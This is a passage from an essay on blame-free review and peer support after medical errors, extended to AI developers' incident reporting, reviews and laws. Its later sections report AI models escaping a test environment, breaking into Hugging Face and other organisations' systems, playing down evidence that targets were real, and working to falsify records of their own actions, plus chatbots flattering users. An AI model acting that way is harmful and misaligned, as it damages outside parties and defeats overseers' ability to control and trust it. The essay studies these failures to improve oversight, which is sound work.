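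About half of the department's 160 clinicians answered the first survey, but only 61 of 175 answered the second. If 77% of those 61 thought support was adequate, that is 47 people. The figure for the whole department could then be from 27% to 92%, depending on what the other 114 thought. The same calculation for the first survey gives 10% to 59%. Neither extreme is likely, but the ranges overlap, so the department's opinion might in principle not have changed.

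A bigger problem than low response rates is that scores would probably improve even without support, because most people feel better as time passes and people tend to ask for help when they feel worst. In the counselling programme in the table, 26 people applied, 11 finished all three sessions and 10 completed both questionnaires. Their scores halved, but without a similar group who had no counselling, nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to it. Nobody knows how the other 16 were doing either.

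Rivera-Chiauzzi and colleagues ran the only randomised trial in either review, assigning some staff to peer support and others to a control group. Six months later, the two groups had recovered equally well, and staff with a trained peer were no more likely to have reached the "thriving" end of Scott's six stages. Without the control group, the researchers would have seen the supported staff recover and could have credited the programme. One trial cannot rule out a modest benefit, though.

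The other evaluations that Simms-Ellis and colleagues found had mixed results. One programme modelled on Missouri's did not significantly change distress or perceived support after three or nine months, and one for nurse anaesthetists did not after a month. Finney's team wrote that fewer staff intended to leave, but this result is statistically significant in the article's text and non-significant in its table. A year after a programme began at a hospital in Bali, staff there rated the safety culture more highly than staff at a comparison hospital did, and the improvement was still there a year later. That study compared only two hospitals and measured opinions.

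Comparing people who use a support programme with people who don't is weak evidence of whether it works. Nurses who had used RISE, the Johns Hopkins programme, scored higher for resilience than other nurses but were also more likely to report some burnout. RISE could have caused either difference, but nurses choose whether to call, and those who call have usually had a harder time. At a children's health system, 63% of distressed staff who were offered support reported burnout, against 75% of those who were not. The units that offered support were probably better places to work in other ways too, which may explain some of the gap.

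The research on peer support that Conway, Conti and colleagues (2026) cite in *Getting by “With a Little Help From My Friends”* mostly shows that users are satisfied and that staff who feel supported are less distressed. Neither finding shows that the programmes work, although the paper says research has "consistently demonstrated the efficacy" of peer support. The paper makes a better case for contacting people without waiting for them to ask. A Spanish programme approached all 135 workers involved in serious events and found that nearly 35% met the definition of a second victim, many of whom would probably never have come forward.

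Some indirect evidence comes from patients. *The effectiveness of one-to-one peer support in mental health services* pooled trials in which people with mental illness got help from others who had been through something similar. Peer support improved recovery by 0.22 standard deviations, a small effect, and made no difference to quality of life. Clinicians who have made an error are in a very different position, but if support helped them by a similar amount, a small trial could easily miss it.

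The evidence gives no basis for saying that support works better before an error than after it. The preparatory studies surveyed people on their knowledge and confidence straight after a class or within a few weeks. Several of the peer support studies surveyed people months after a programme began, about their distress or plans to leave, and a benefit is much harder to show on those terms.

### Savings on paper

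Moran and colleagues calculated that the RISE peer support program could save a hospital $1.81 million a year by reducing turnover and absence among nurses, or about $22,600 for each nurse who called. The total implies about 80 calls a year. These estimates come from a model that has to assume how many of the nurses would otherwise have left or gone sick, and a trial would need to test that assumption.

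*Economic Value of Peer Support Program in German Hospitals* also relies on simulation. In 100,000 simulated pairs of cases, the share with neither sick leave nor a departure was 36.9% with a programme and 29.0% without. *Economic Evaluation of Proactive PTSI Mitigation Programs for Public Safety Personnel*, a review that also covers firefighters and other emergency workers, found returns on investment ranging from a loss of 20% to a gain of 3,560%. The programmes differed, but a range that wide also suggests the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. Replacing a nurse is expensive, so even a small reduction in turnover could cover the cost of a volunteer scheme, but nobody has yet shown that such schemes reduce turnover.

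### When talking about it may do harm

Support needs good evidence behind it because even a kind conversation can't always be assumed harmless, as psychological debriefing shows. In the 1980s Jeffrey Mitchell, a former firefighter and paramedic, designed a structured group session for emergency crews, held within days of a terrible event. A leader takes the crew through what happened, what they thought and felt, and what symptoms to expect. Others adapted the method for individual survivors, often as a single session.

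Rose, Bisson and colleagues reviewed the trials of single-session debriefing for Cochrane in 2002. They found that it neither prevented PTSD nor reduced distress, and concluded that organisations should stop making it compulsory. In one trial of burns patients, 26% of those debriefed had PTSD 13 months later, against 9% of the others. The debriefed patients had worse burns and more symptoms at the start, so debriefing may not have caused the difference. If debriefing does do harm, it may be because retelling the event in detail so soon strengthens the memory, or because a list of symptoms teaches people to expect them.

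Most of these trials tested the method on injured people one at a time, so they are weaker evidence about the work groups for which Mitchell designed it. Amy Adler and colleagues randomly assigned platoons of American peacekeepers in Kosovo and found that group debriefing neither helped nor harmed them much. In a later trial with soldiers back from Iraq, they tested a version that spends less time on retelling events and more on the return home. Among soldiers who had seen heavy combat, those who received this version reported fewer PTSD symptoms four months later than those who received standard stress education.

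A peer support conversation differs from a psychological debriefing as long as it stays voluntary and the volunteer does not press for details. High and Forest recommend focusing on how the person feels rather than on the event, which complicates Wu's advice to start by asking what happened. A hospital that contacts everyone after a serious incident should also make it easy to say no. The trials are not evidence against holding a meeting to clarify the facts. Staff in 18 studies wanted such a meeting, and it resembles an after-action review more than therapy.

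### Treating moral injury

Clinicians who remain unwell need professional treatment, but Simms-Ellis and colleagues found no study that tested such treatment for staff after a patient safety incident. The closest evidence comes from studies of veterans.

Litz and his colleagues based a therapy called adaptive disclosure on their theory of moral injury. The patient describes the event aloud and then, with the therapist's help, imagines talking about it to someone who matters, such as a dead friend or a person whose moral judgement they respect. The patient also plans ways to make amends. In a 2021 trial with 122 Marines and sailors who had PTSD from war, adaptive disclosure did no worse than a version of cognitive processing therapy, a standard treatment. In a 2024 trial with 174 veterans, a longer version of adaptive disclosure improved everyday functioning more than a therapy that dealt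 only with current problems.

Trauma-informed guilt reduction is more specific to errors. Over six sessions, a therapist helps the patient work out how much of the responsibility was really theirs, for instance by separating what they knew at the time from what they learned later. They then look for ways to live by the values the guilt expresses. In 2022, Sonya Norman and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned 145 veterans to this treatment or to supportive conversations with a therapist. Half of those who had the guilt treatment no longer met the criteria for PTSD, against 14% of the others. The improvements in PTSD and depression lasted six months, but the advantage on guilt did not.

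In a smaller trial, Shira Maguen and colleagues treated veterans troubled by having killed. About half got the treatment at once, and at the end they had fewer PTSD symptoms than those who had waited. This was a pilot with 33 people, and a waiting list is a weak comparison.

These trials show that therapists can help people who have done or seen something they cannot forgive. A doctor who gave the wrong drug might well benefit from separating what she knew at the time from what she learned afterwards. But the veterans had PTSD, and most clinicians who make an error do not. Therapy also cannot repair the kind of injury Shay describes if the managers who betrayed the person are still in charge.

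### What nobody has measured

Kyriakeli and colleagues sorted their 44 studies by what the researchers measured. Forty measured distress or recovery, and 21 measured effects on work, such as burnout or the wish to leave. None tracked over time whether people left or took sick leave. Five measured something related to safety, and only one measured whether clinicians were open with patients. None tracked error reporting or speaking up over time.

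In the study of openness, 12.5% of the Romanian nurses surveyed had ever told a patient about an adverse event. Those who rated their hospital's safety culture more highly were more likely to have apologised. In the most striking safety result, adverse events fell from 50 to 33 among intensive care nurses who took part in a mindfulness programme. But the hospital had also changed its reporting procedures and the way it handled blame, so it is unclear whether there were fewer events or just fewer reports, and which change was responsible.

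There is reasonably good evidence that these programmes make staff more aware of the help available and more satisfied with it. Surveys suggest they might also reduce distress, but the one randomised trial found no difference, so this remains uncertain. No one has tested the claims that matter most to patients, that supported clinicians hide fewer errors, tell families more and give safer care.

One trial could test both preparation and peer support. Researchers would randomly assign hospital units to a preparatory course, to contact from peer supporters for everyone involved in a serious incident, to both, or to whatever the hospital already offers. They would enrol staff before anything went wrong, then use hospital records to find serious incidents, rather than wait for distressed people to volunteer, and follow everyone involved for a year. Interviewers who did not know which unit a person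 came from would measure distress. Payroll records would show who had left or taken sick leave, and families could say whether anyone had told them about the error.

If peer support helps clinicians about as much as it helps people with mental illness, the trial would need about 650 affected staff, half with support and half without, to detect the benefit by the usual statistical standards. Because every unit counts in both comparisons, the same 650 people would also be enough to detect an effect of that size from the course. If 15% of staff were involved in a serious incident each year, researchers would need to enrol about 4,300 people for a year, and more to allow for dropouts and for similarities between colleagues on the same unit. Testing whether the course makes peer support work better would take roughly four times as many people.

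## How AI companies report and review their failures now

AI developers have begun to publish reviews of their failures, but they have not tested protection from blame or peer support on their own staff. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests. Nobody was physically hurt, so neither company had to answer to a bereaved family.

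### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, some of them got out of their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

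OpenAI did not know the source of the attack either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. After a security alert two days later, OpenAI staff traced the attack to the company's own models, and OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July.

OpenAI led the investigation, with help from outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, and a safety committee of its board oversaw the work. It also invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the models behaved. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions two days after the first account and said the company was still trying to understand what had happened. OpenAI staff gave more detail at a security conference on 5 August. The company published its full report on 26 August, the same day METR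 and Redwood published their findings.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's 37-page report leaves out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the models. She also found the report less technical than the review Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier. Even so, few companies publish this much about a failure within six weeks.

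The report includes a short record of what people knew and decided. In late May, an internal team noticed a model using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, which it was not supposed to do. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the same kind of behaviour. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff took the affected system offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the models were inside Hugging Face's systems four days later.

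OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wrote that the signals "should have". Only the second wording admits a fault, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the difference was deliberate.

Like a blameless postmortem, the report names none of the staff. But a blameless postmortem also examines why each decision made sense at the time, and OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. Perhaps they had seen odd behaviour in tests before, or did not know who had the authority to stop one. Toft's inquiry into the Nottingham death did answer such questions, which is how it found that ward staff routinely asked for both drugs together. OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

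OpenAI has changed its rules so that severe alerts page researchers and security staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It also plans to specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Because someone now has to be confident enough to let a test continue, rather than confident enough to stop it as in June, a junior person on call at night should find it easier to be cautious.

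### What the outside reviewers could examine

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the outside review. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read records of about 1,300 model runs, with the help of AI, and talked to nine researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

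OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, so the review did not cover the signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May. They agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. The review excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though METR could describe the terms and say whether a removal mattered. METR reported that, apart from the places it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

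The review is therefore good evidence about the models, but no outsider has published an assessment of how the staff responded. METR also acknowledges that, like any invited reviewer, it depends on good relations with the companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It says this pressure affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that it stands by its conclusions.

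The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an air crash without an invitation and demand records and testimony, and it publishes its findings whether or not the airline likes them. The Decoder reports that METR wants deeper investigations of AI incidents in which investigators can run the models involved, read complete records, search the training data and interview staff. Narrower early reviews could establish the basic facts sooner. But a company can refuse any of this as long as access is voluntary.

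### Anthropic revises its verdict

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July, found signs of trouble and stopped all hacking tests the same day. They reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. On 27 July Anthropic notified the two organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed the break-ins. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

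A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environment, had left it connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access and were in a simulation. The models looked for their targets and found real ones.

Before the crash of TWA Flight 514, one airline knew about the confusing clearance and warned only its own pilots. In this case, a rival company acted on a public warning within two days and found break-ins that had gone unnoticed for months. The contrast is one of the better arguments for disclosing failures early.

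Anthropic first judged the cases to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in how the models behaved. It wrote that, in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Here the phrase means not blaming Irregular. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not describe which of its staff had checked the connection or what they had assumed.

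By the end of August the verdict had changed. Anthropic now described the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two faults in the models, in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which concluded that the models had played down evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed, because it had relied on their written reasoning.

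Anthropic also disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

A company that sells a model has an interest in blaming the test environment rather than the model, so the July verdict deserved some suspicion. Anthropic publicly reversed it six weeks later, which counts in the company's favour. Hospitals that use CANDOR likewise go back to the family when they learn more. However, many people may only ever hear the first version.

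METR agreed to investigate the Anthropic cases as well, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. The eight-week agreement can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took actions that nobody had authorised.

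### Channels inside the companies

Published reviews depend on someone inside the company speaking up first. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise it. The company dropped the threat and later that year published a policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's safety policy has also promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously and without retaliation.

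Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to maintain an anonymous reporting channel and has protected employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. Developers must also give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. These updates address a common complaint among hospital staff, who often stop reporting because nobody tells them what happened.

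These channels are hard to judge from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median was 20% in the governance section, which covers risk culture, audits and board oversight. A company that matched the best company on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most could improve a lot by copying one another.

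Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior officer responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores are based on written promises. The hospital units Edmondson studied probably all had the same policy on reporting drug errors, but their staff differed a great deal in how freely they talked about mistakes.

The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats the report and adds a correction after OpenAI disputed it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company did not dispute that senior staff in other teams now handle separate risks, such as biology and hacking, and said they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of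 safety. The head of the Preparedness team moved to work on AI that improves itself.

OpenAI made the change, which it called streamlining, while preparing to sell shares to the public. There is a reasonable case for it, because people who assess a risk may notice more if they work beside the engineers who create it. But in May and June OpenAI's staff had each seen part of the problem, and nobody responsible for stopping it had put the parts together. Dividing up the risks makes it harder to combine what people have seen, unless someone else is doing so. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI does promise a more centralised process for incidents, and acknowledges that behaviour like this does not fit neatly into existing categories of safety or security.

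### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover serious incidents at frontier AI developers, or soon will.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and its code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk | Much the same | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and major security breaches |
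| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and 10 for a death |
| Who is protected | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical risks | Nobody specifically, so staff rely on general state employment law | Workers, contractors and former staff who report a breach of the Act |
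| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duty to report since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The deadlines in the EU column come from the code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The Act itself only requires companies to report "without undue delay".

California's law focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. A company would not normally have to report that a teenager had died after long conversations with its chatbot. From July 2027, a separate California law will require companies to report each year how often their companion chatbots refer users to crisis services, but not to report deaths. Under the EU rules, a single death can count as a serious incident if the company has good reason to think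 its model contributed.

It is unclear whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was injured, so the law would cover it only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The deception would also have to have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and to have shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found the models working on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which might qualify. OpenAI could argue that the models were trying to fool the test's scoring.

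The law also leaves out some of the people most likely to notice a problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect outside companies that test models, whether they make reports or help a government investigation. Irregular, which built Anthropic's test environment, is one such company.

### Whether a report stays confidential

Pilots who report to NASA get confidentiality and some immunity, and American hospitals have a comparable arrangement. Since 2005, federal law has let hospitals send their analyses of errors to patient safety organisations, independent bodies that study errors across many hospitals. In most cases, courts cannot order anyone to hand over these analyses, patients' lawyers cannot use them as evidence, and hospitals may not punish employees for making such reports in good faith. The patient's medical records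 stay available to both sides in a lawsuit.

None of the AI laws offers this combination. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and employees' reports from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them under that law. But the state can pass the reports to other agencies, and its attorney general enforces the same AI law. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor may see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed.

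California's arrangement is almost the reverse of aviation's. Any pilot can read what went wrong in a report sent to NASA, but the FAA does not learn who sent it. In California the government learns which company had the incident, and other developers must wait for a yearly summary that leaves out the companies' names. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

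They may not learn much from it. The part of the law reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database, requires a report to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require the report to explain causes, and no analyst has the job of phoning the engineer, whereas NASA's analysts can phone a pilot.

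In Europe, officials must keep companies' information confidential, but the AI Office, which receives the reports, also helps enforce the rules, and companies that break them can be fined. The FAA's first reporting scheme had a similar weakness and received no reports in six months, but it was voluntary. Reporting is mandatory in Europe, so companies will probably file something, but their lawyers have good reason to keep it short.

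### When a candid review becomes evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, including emails and internal reviews. What employees write about their own work generally counts as the company's own statement. A plaintiff usually cannot use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, a rule meant to avoid discouraging repairs. Many courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair. A company can therefore replace a faulty safeguard with little legal risk, but a jury may see an engineer's honest account of why it failed.

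OpenAI was in this position when it wrote its report. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told it to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before the report came out, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened his own investigation by early September. He had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier in return for binding promises on safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites a Politico story.

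The passages in OpenAI's review about what its staff saw in May and June are the most useful to other developers and the most damaging to the company in court. A lawyer trying to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack would start with those passages and quote the "should have".

Companies usually respond by putting lawyers in charge. OpenAI wrote that it had hired its outside experts, including CrowdStrike, "to assist counsel". American law often lets companies withhold work done for a lawyer who expects a lawsuit. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it, because the bank would have wanted much the same report anyway.

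The protection also has a drawback for staff, because it belongs to the company. An engineer who tells the company's lawyers what she assumed on the night of an incident cannot stop the company from later giving that interview to prosecutors. A pilot who sends a report to NASA does not depend on the airline in this way. Other engineers also learn very little from a review that only lawyers may read.

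OpenAI's report shows that a company can publish a good deal while under investigation. Lawsuits against Michigan's hospitals fell after staff began admitting errors, which also suggests that companies may be too afraid to admit theirs. But the hospitals were settling with individual patients, whereas OpenAI faces state governments. No AI developer appears to have published a comparable review of a death that a family blames on its chatbot.

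### Proposals for a confidential reporting body

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and sets out the choices a designer has to make, including whether a regulator receives the reports, whether near misses count, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report arrives. It also discusses how mandatory reports above some threshold could fit with a voluntary channel, and the need to clarify reporters' legal position.

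An AI scheme modelled on ASRS would take voluntary reports from individual engineers, testers and contractors as well as companies. An agency with no power to punish AI companies would run it, phone the people who filed reports for details, remove names and send out warnings. Congress would have to keep the reports out of court, as it did for hospitals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's centre for testing AI models, could host the scheme. It already investigates building collapses, and federal law bars anyone from using its reports on those collapses in a suit for damages.

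Reports would be much harder to anonymise than in aviation. ASRS receives reports from a very large workforce, so a report about a confusing runway could have come from almost anyone. Stelling and colleagues found only 12 companies that had published safety frameworks. Anyone in the field would probably recognise the company from a description of the model or the test, and its managers might recognise the engineer. The agency could combine several incidents into one warning or delay publication, but either would make the warning less useful. Some details would also have to stay secret because they would help attackers.

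Another objection is that companies would use the scheme to hide evidence. Hospitals have faced this accusation. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not withhold incident reports by placing them in its patient safety system if state law required it to keep them. A company that expected a lawsuit might likewise send its worst documents to the agency and claim that nobody else could see them. Congress could deal with much of this by protecting only the accounts that people write for the scheme and letting courts obtain the logs, emails and test results.

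Immunity is harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. ASRS waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, and OpenAI deliberately turned off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The staff who advised letting the test run on 27 June are much more like the pilot. A scheme could protect them from dismissal and from having their own accounts of the event used against them, while their employer remained liable for how it set up the test.

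Families would still lose evidence if an engineer's confidential account were the only record that someone had known about a danger, because a court would never see it. Their lawyers could question the engineer under oath, but only if they knew whom to ask.

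## Which practices fit the work of AI developers

A reporting scheme modelled on NASA's would treat AI engineers much like pilots, and case reviews and peer support would treat them much like doctors. AI engineering differs from both jobs in several ways, some of which matter far more than others.

### How far the comparison holds

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm if that person caused it, had some control over it, and knew or should have known it could happen. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) explains why AI developers rarely meet all three conditions. Large teams build each system, nobody directs it from moment to moment once it is in use, and even its makers often cannot predict what it will do. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

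Hospital deaths involve many people too. Pharmacists, ward staff and two doctors all had a part in Wayne Jowett's death, and the inquiry still worked out how their actions combined. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons for AI from earlier disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Some engineers knew that a rubber seal could fail in cold weather, but they belonged to different teams at NASA and its contractors. When no one person can see the whole failure, people have more reason to review it together. But having so many contributors makes it harder for anyone to say "this was mine", as Bosk's surgeons did.

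A bigger difference is that AI developers are further from the person harmed. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT and says it had no information for three months while the police examined his devices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His father told reporters for KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the word "flourishing" and its Greek equivalent came up 32 times in three sessions. Most of those answers would probably look harmless on their own, so a reviewer could not find the error as easily as if it were a wrong syringe.

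Harm from a chatbot can also be too rare for a test to catch and still affect many people. If one user in 100,000 would react badly to a new version, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of including none of them, but a release to 100 million users would harm about 1,000. In this respect chatbots are more like medicines than operations, because rare side effects of drugs are often discovered only when doctors report them after approval.

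Another objection is that blameless review is meant for mistakes, whereas AI developers accept risks. They often do, but some accidents in other industries also came from accepted risks. Boeing put a new control system into its 737 MAX airliner and argued to regulators that the system's record on a military tanker was evidence enough. The system worked differently on the airliner, nobody explained the differences to pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed. A promise not to punish honest errors would have suited the pilots and mechanics, but not the managers who made that argument.

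Software engineers also have no licence to lose. Computing associations have codes of ethics, but Goetze notes that they rarely censure anyone and that expelled members can keep working. RaDonda Vaught answered to a nursing board that was independent of her hospital. If an AI engineer made the same kind of error, normally only their employer would judge it, and the employer may be partly at fault.

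The last objection is that some AI failures might be too large to learn from afterwards. People in aviation learned much of what they know from crashes, but it would be terrible to learn what a checklist should contain from an AI disaster that killed millions. Kroll and colleagues think such scenarios distract from harm that is already happening, yet some of the methods they recommend don't need a disaster. In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons, which makes it easier to voice doubts. In chaos engineering, operators deliberately break parts of a running system to practise recovering. These methods help with a very large failure only if people can imagine it in time or if smaller failures give warning of it, and neither is guaranteed.

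### What a company can and can't copy

Kroll and colleagues find the same conditions behind many disasters: underestimated risks, incentives that favour growth, constant rush, a dislike of bad news, and the belief that a system is safe if its parts are safe. They also describe how blame gets passed down to whoever was closest to the accident. When an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise her. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. An AI company's on-call engineers and human reviewers could easily end up in the same position.

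All of these examples are disasters, so they cannot show how dangerous each condition is. Plenty of organisations are rushed and dislike bad news, and most never have a disaster. The list is more useful as a set of things to look for.

Kroll and colleagues' warning about their own advice is at least as valuable as the advice. They borrow it from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who complained that engineers treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. A company can copy the format of a postmortem in an afternoon, but whether its staff write honestly in it depends on what happened to the last person who did and whether managers changed anything as a result. Documents can even do harm if people mistake paperwork for safety. Kroll and colleagues found little research on whether the many templates for documenting AI models make anyone safer.

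Still, they think software companies have already shown that they can restrain themselves, at least over outages. Google's reliability engineers, who also developed its postmortems, use an "error budget". A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes each month. Once it has used up those minutes, new features have to wait. Managers can override the rule, but they then have to go through a postmortem. Leaders accepted the rule in advance because they had a commercial interest in reliability, and the engineers no longer had to win the same argument before every launch.

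An AI developer might base its error budget on warning signs, such as how often a model encourages a delusion in test conversations, and stop a launch when they pass a limit. It could not decently base the budget on deaths, because that would mean allowing some number of them. Developers also have less commercial reason to enforce such a limit than to prevent outages, because customers complain about an outage at once, but many of them like a chatbot that flatters them.

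### Whether developers feel responsible

Researchers interviewed 40 American developers of machine-learning tools that make predictions for health care. About 70% made remarks that showed moral engagement with the harm their tools could do, but most of these remarks showed only awareness of a moral issue. Fewer developers accepted responsibility or mentioned something they could do about the issue. The researchers also counted eight ways developers played down possible harms or passed responsibility to someone else.

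Other developers have offered similar excuses. In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf discuss interviews with people who worked on free software for making deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people. Some said the software was only a tool, that someone else would have built it anyway, or that the open-source licence, which they had chosen, stopped them from controlling its use. Others on the project tried to make harmful uses harder.

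Tricia Griffin, an ethicist at Maastricht University, interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers for her doctorate and came away more sympathetic to them. In the university's *AI's moral architects*, she says most developers know they are making moral choices, but they face those choices alone and with little training. One developer had to balance fairness against safety and settled on a compromise without understanding what it gave up. Developers who object to a request can quit, blow the whistle and probably lose their careers, or quietly do the work badly and claim that it wasn't technically possible.

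*Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article on developers' professional identity, likewise concludes that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their job description but have no community that will examine their decisions. Griffin points out that at conferences they question each other's models only on technical grounds. At the surgeons' M&M, for all its faults, colleagues ask each other why they did what they did.

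These interviews suggest a different problem from the one in medicine, where the doctors Collins and colleagues interviewed blamed themselves too readily. If many product engineers feel too little responsibility, reassuring them may be the wrong response. Safety staff may feel too much responsibility, judging by how many people in Greenberg's survey reported guilt. But nobody has interviewed engineers whose own product a family blames for a death, and they may react quite differently from people discussing hypothetical harm.

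### Owing something without being to blame

Goetze thinks developers owe something to the people their systems harm, even if nobody is to blame. He compares them to parents whose child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner. We expect the parents to apologise, help clean up and check that the cousin is all right, and we would think badly of them if they only scolded the child.

*Moral entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) uses its title term for the tie between parents and a child they have shaped so much that nobody can say exactly where their own agency ends and the child's begins. Developers have a similar tie to their systems, because they choose the training data, decide what to reward and judge when the training is finished. If a system then causes harm, its developers ought to apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where they can, and change the system or the way they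 build it. The paper notes that taking responsibility may mean accepting fault, taking on obligations, or fulfilling them. A developer can take on obligations and fulfil them without accepting fault.

This gives an engineer a way to act on the feeling that Williams described in his lorry driver, without requiring a confession of guilt. But it could also excuse developers who are at fault. Grodzinsky and colleagues insist that developers who release a learning system without working hard to foresee its dangers are directly responsible, and that "entanglement" is too gentle a word for them. Their example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after a 2023 fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Altman blamed a bug in an open-source library and wrote that "we feel awful about this", which they read as feeling awful without feeling responsible. In Goetze's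 terms, Altman had met some obligations, by fixing the bug and telling users, without accepting fault.

Goetze's measure of entanglement has another problem, because he thinks the obligation is stronger when the role matters more to a person's identity. An engineer who sees the work as just a job would then owe a grieving family less than a colleague who identifies with it, which seems backwards. It would be safer to tie the obligation to what a person did and could have changed, and to expect the company to meet most of it, since a family can hardly receive hundreds of apologies.

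### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

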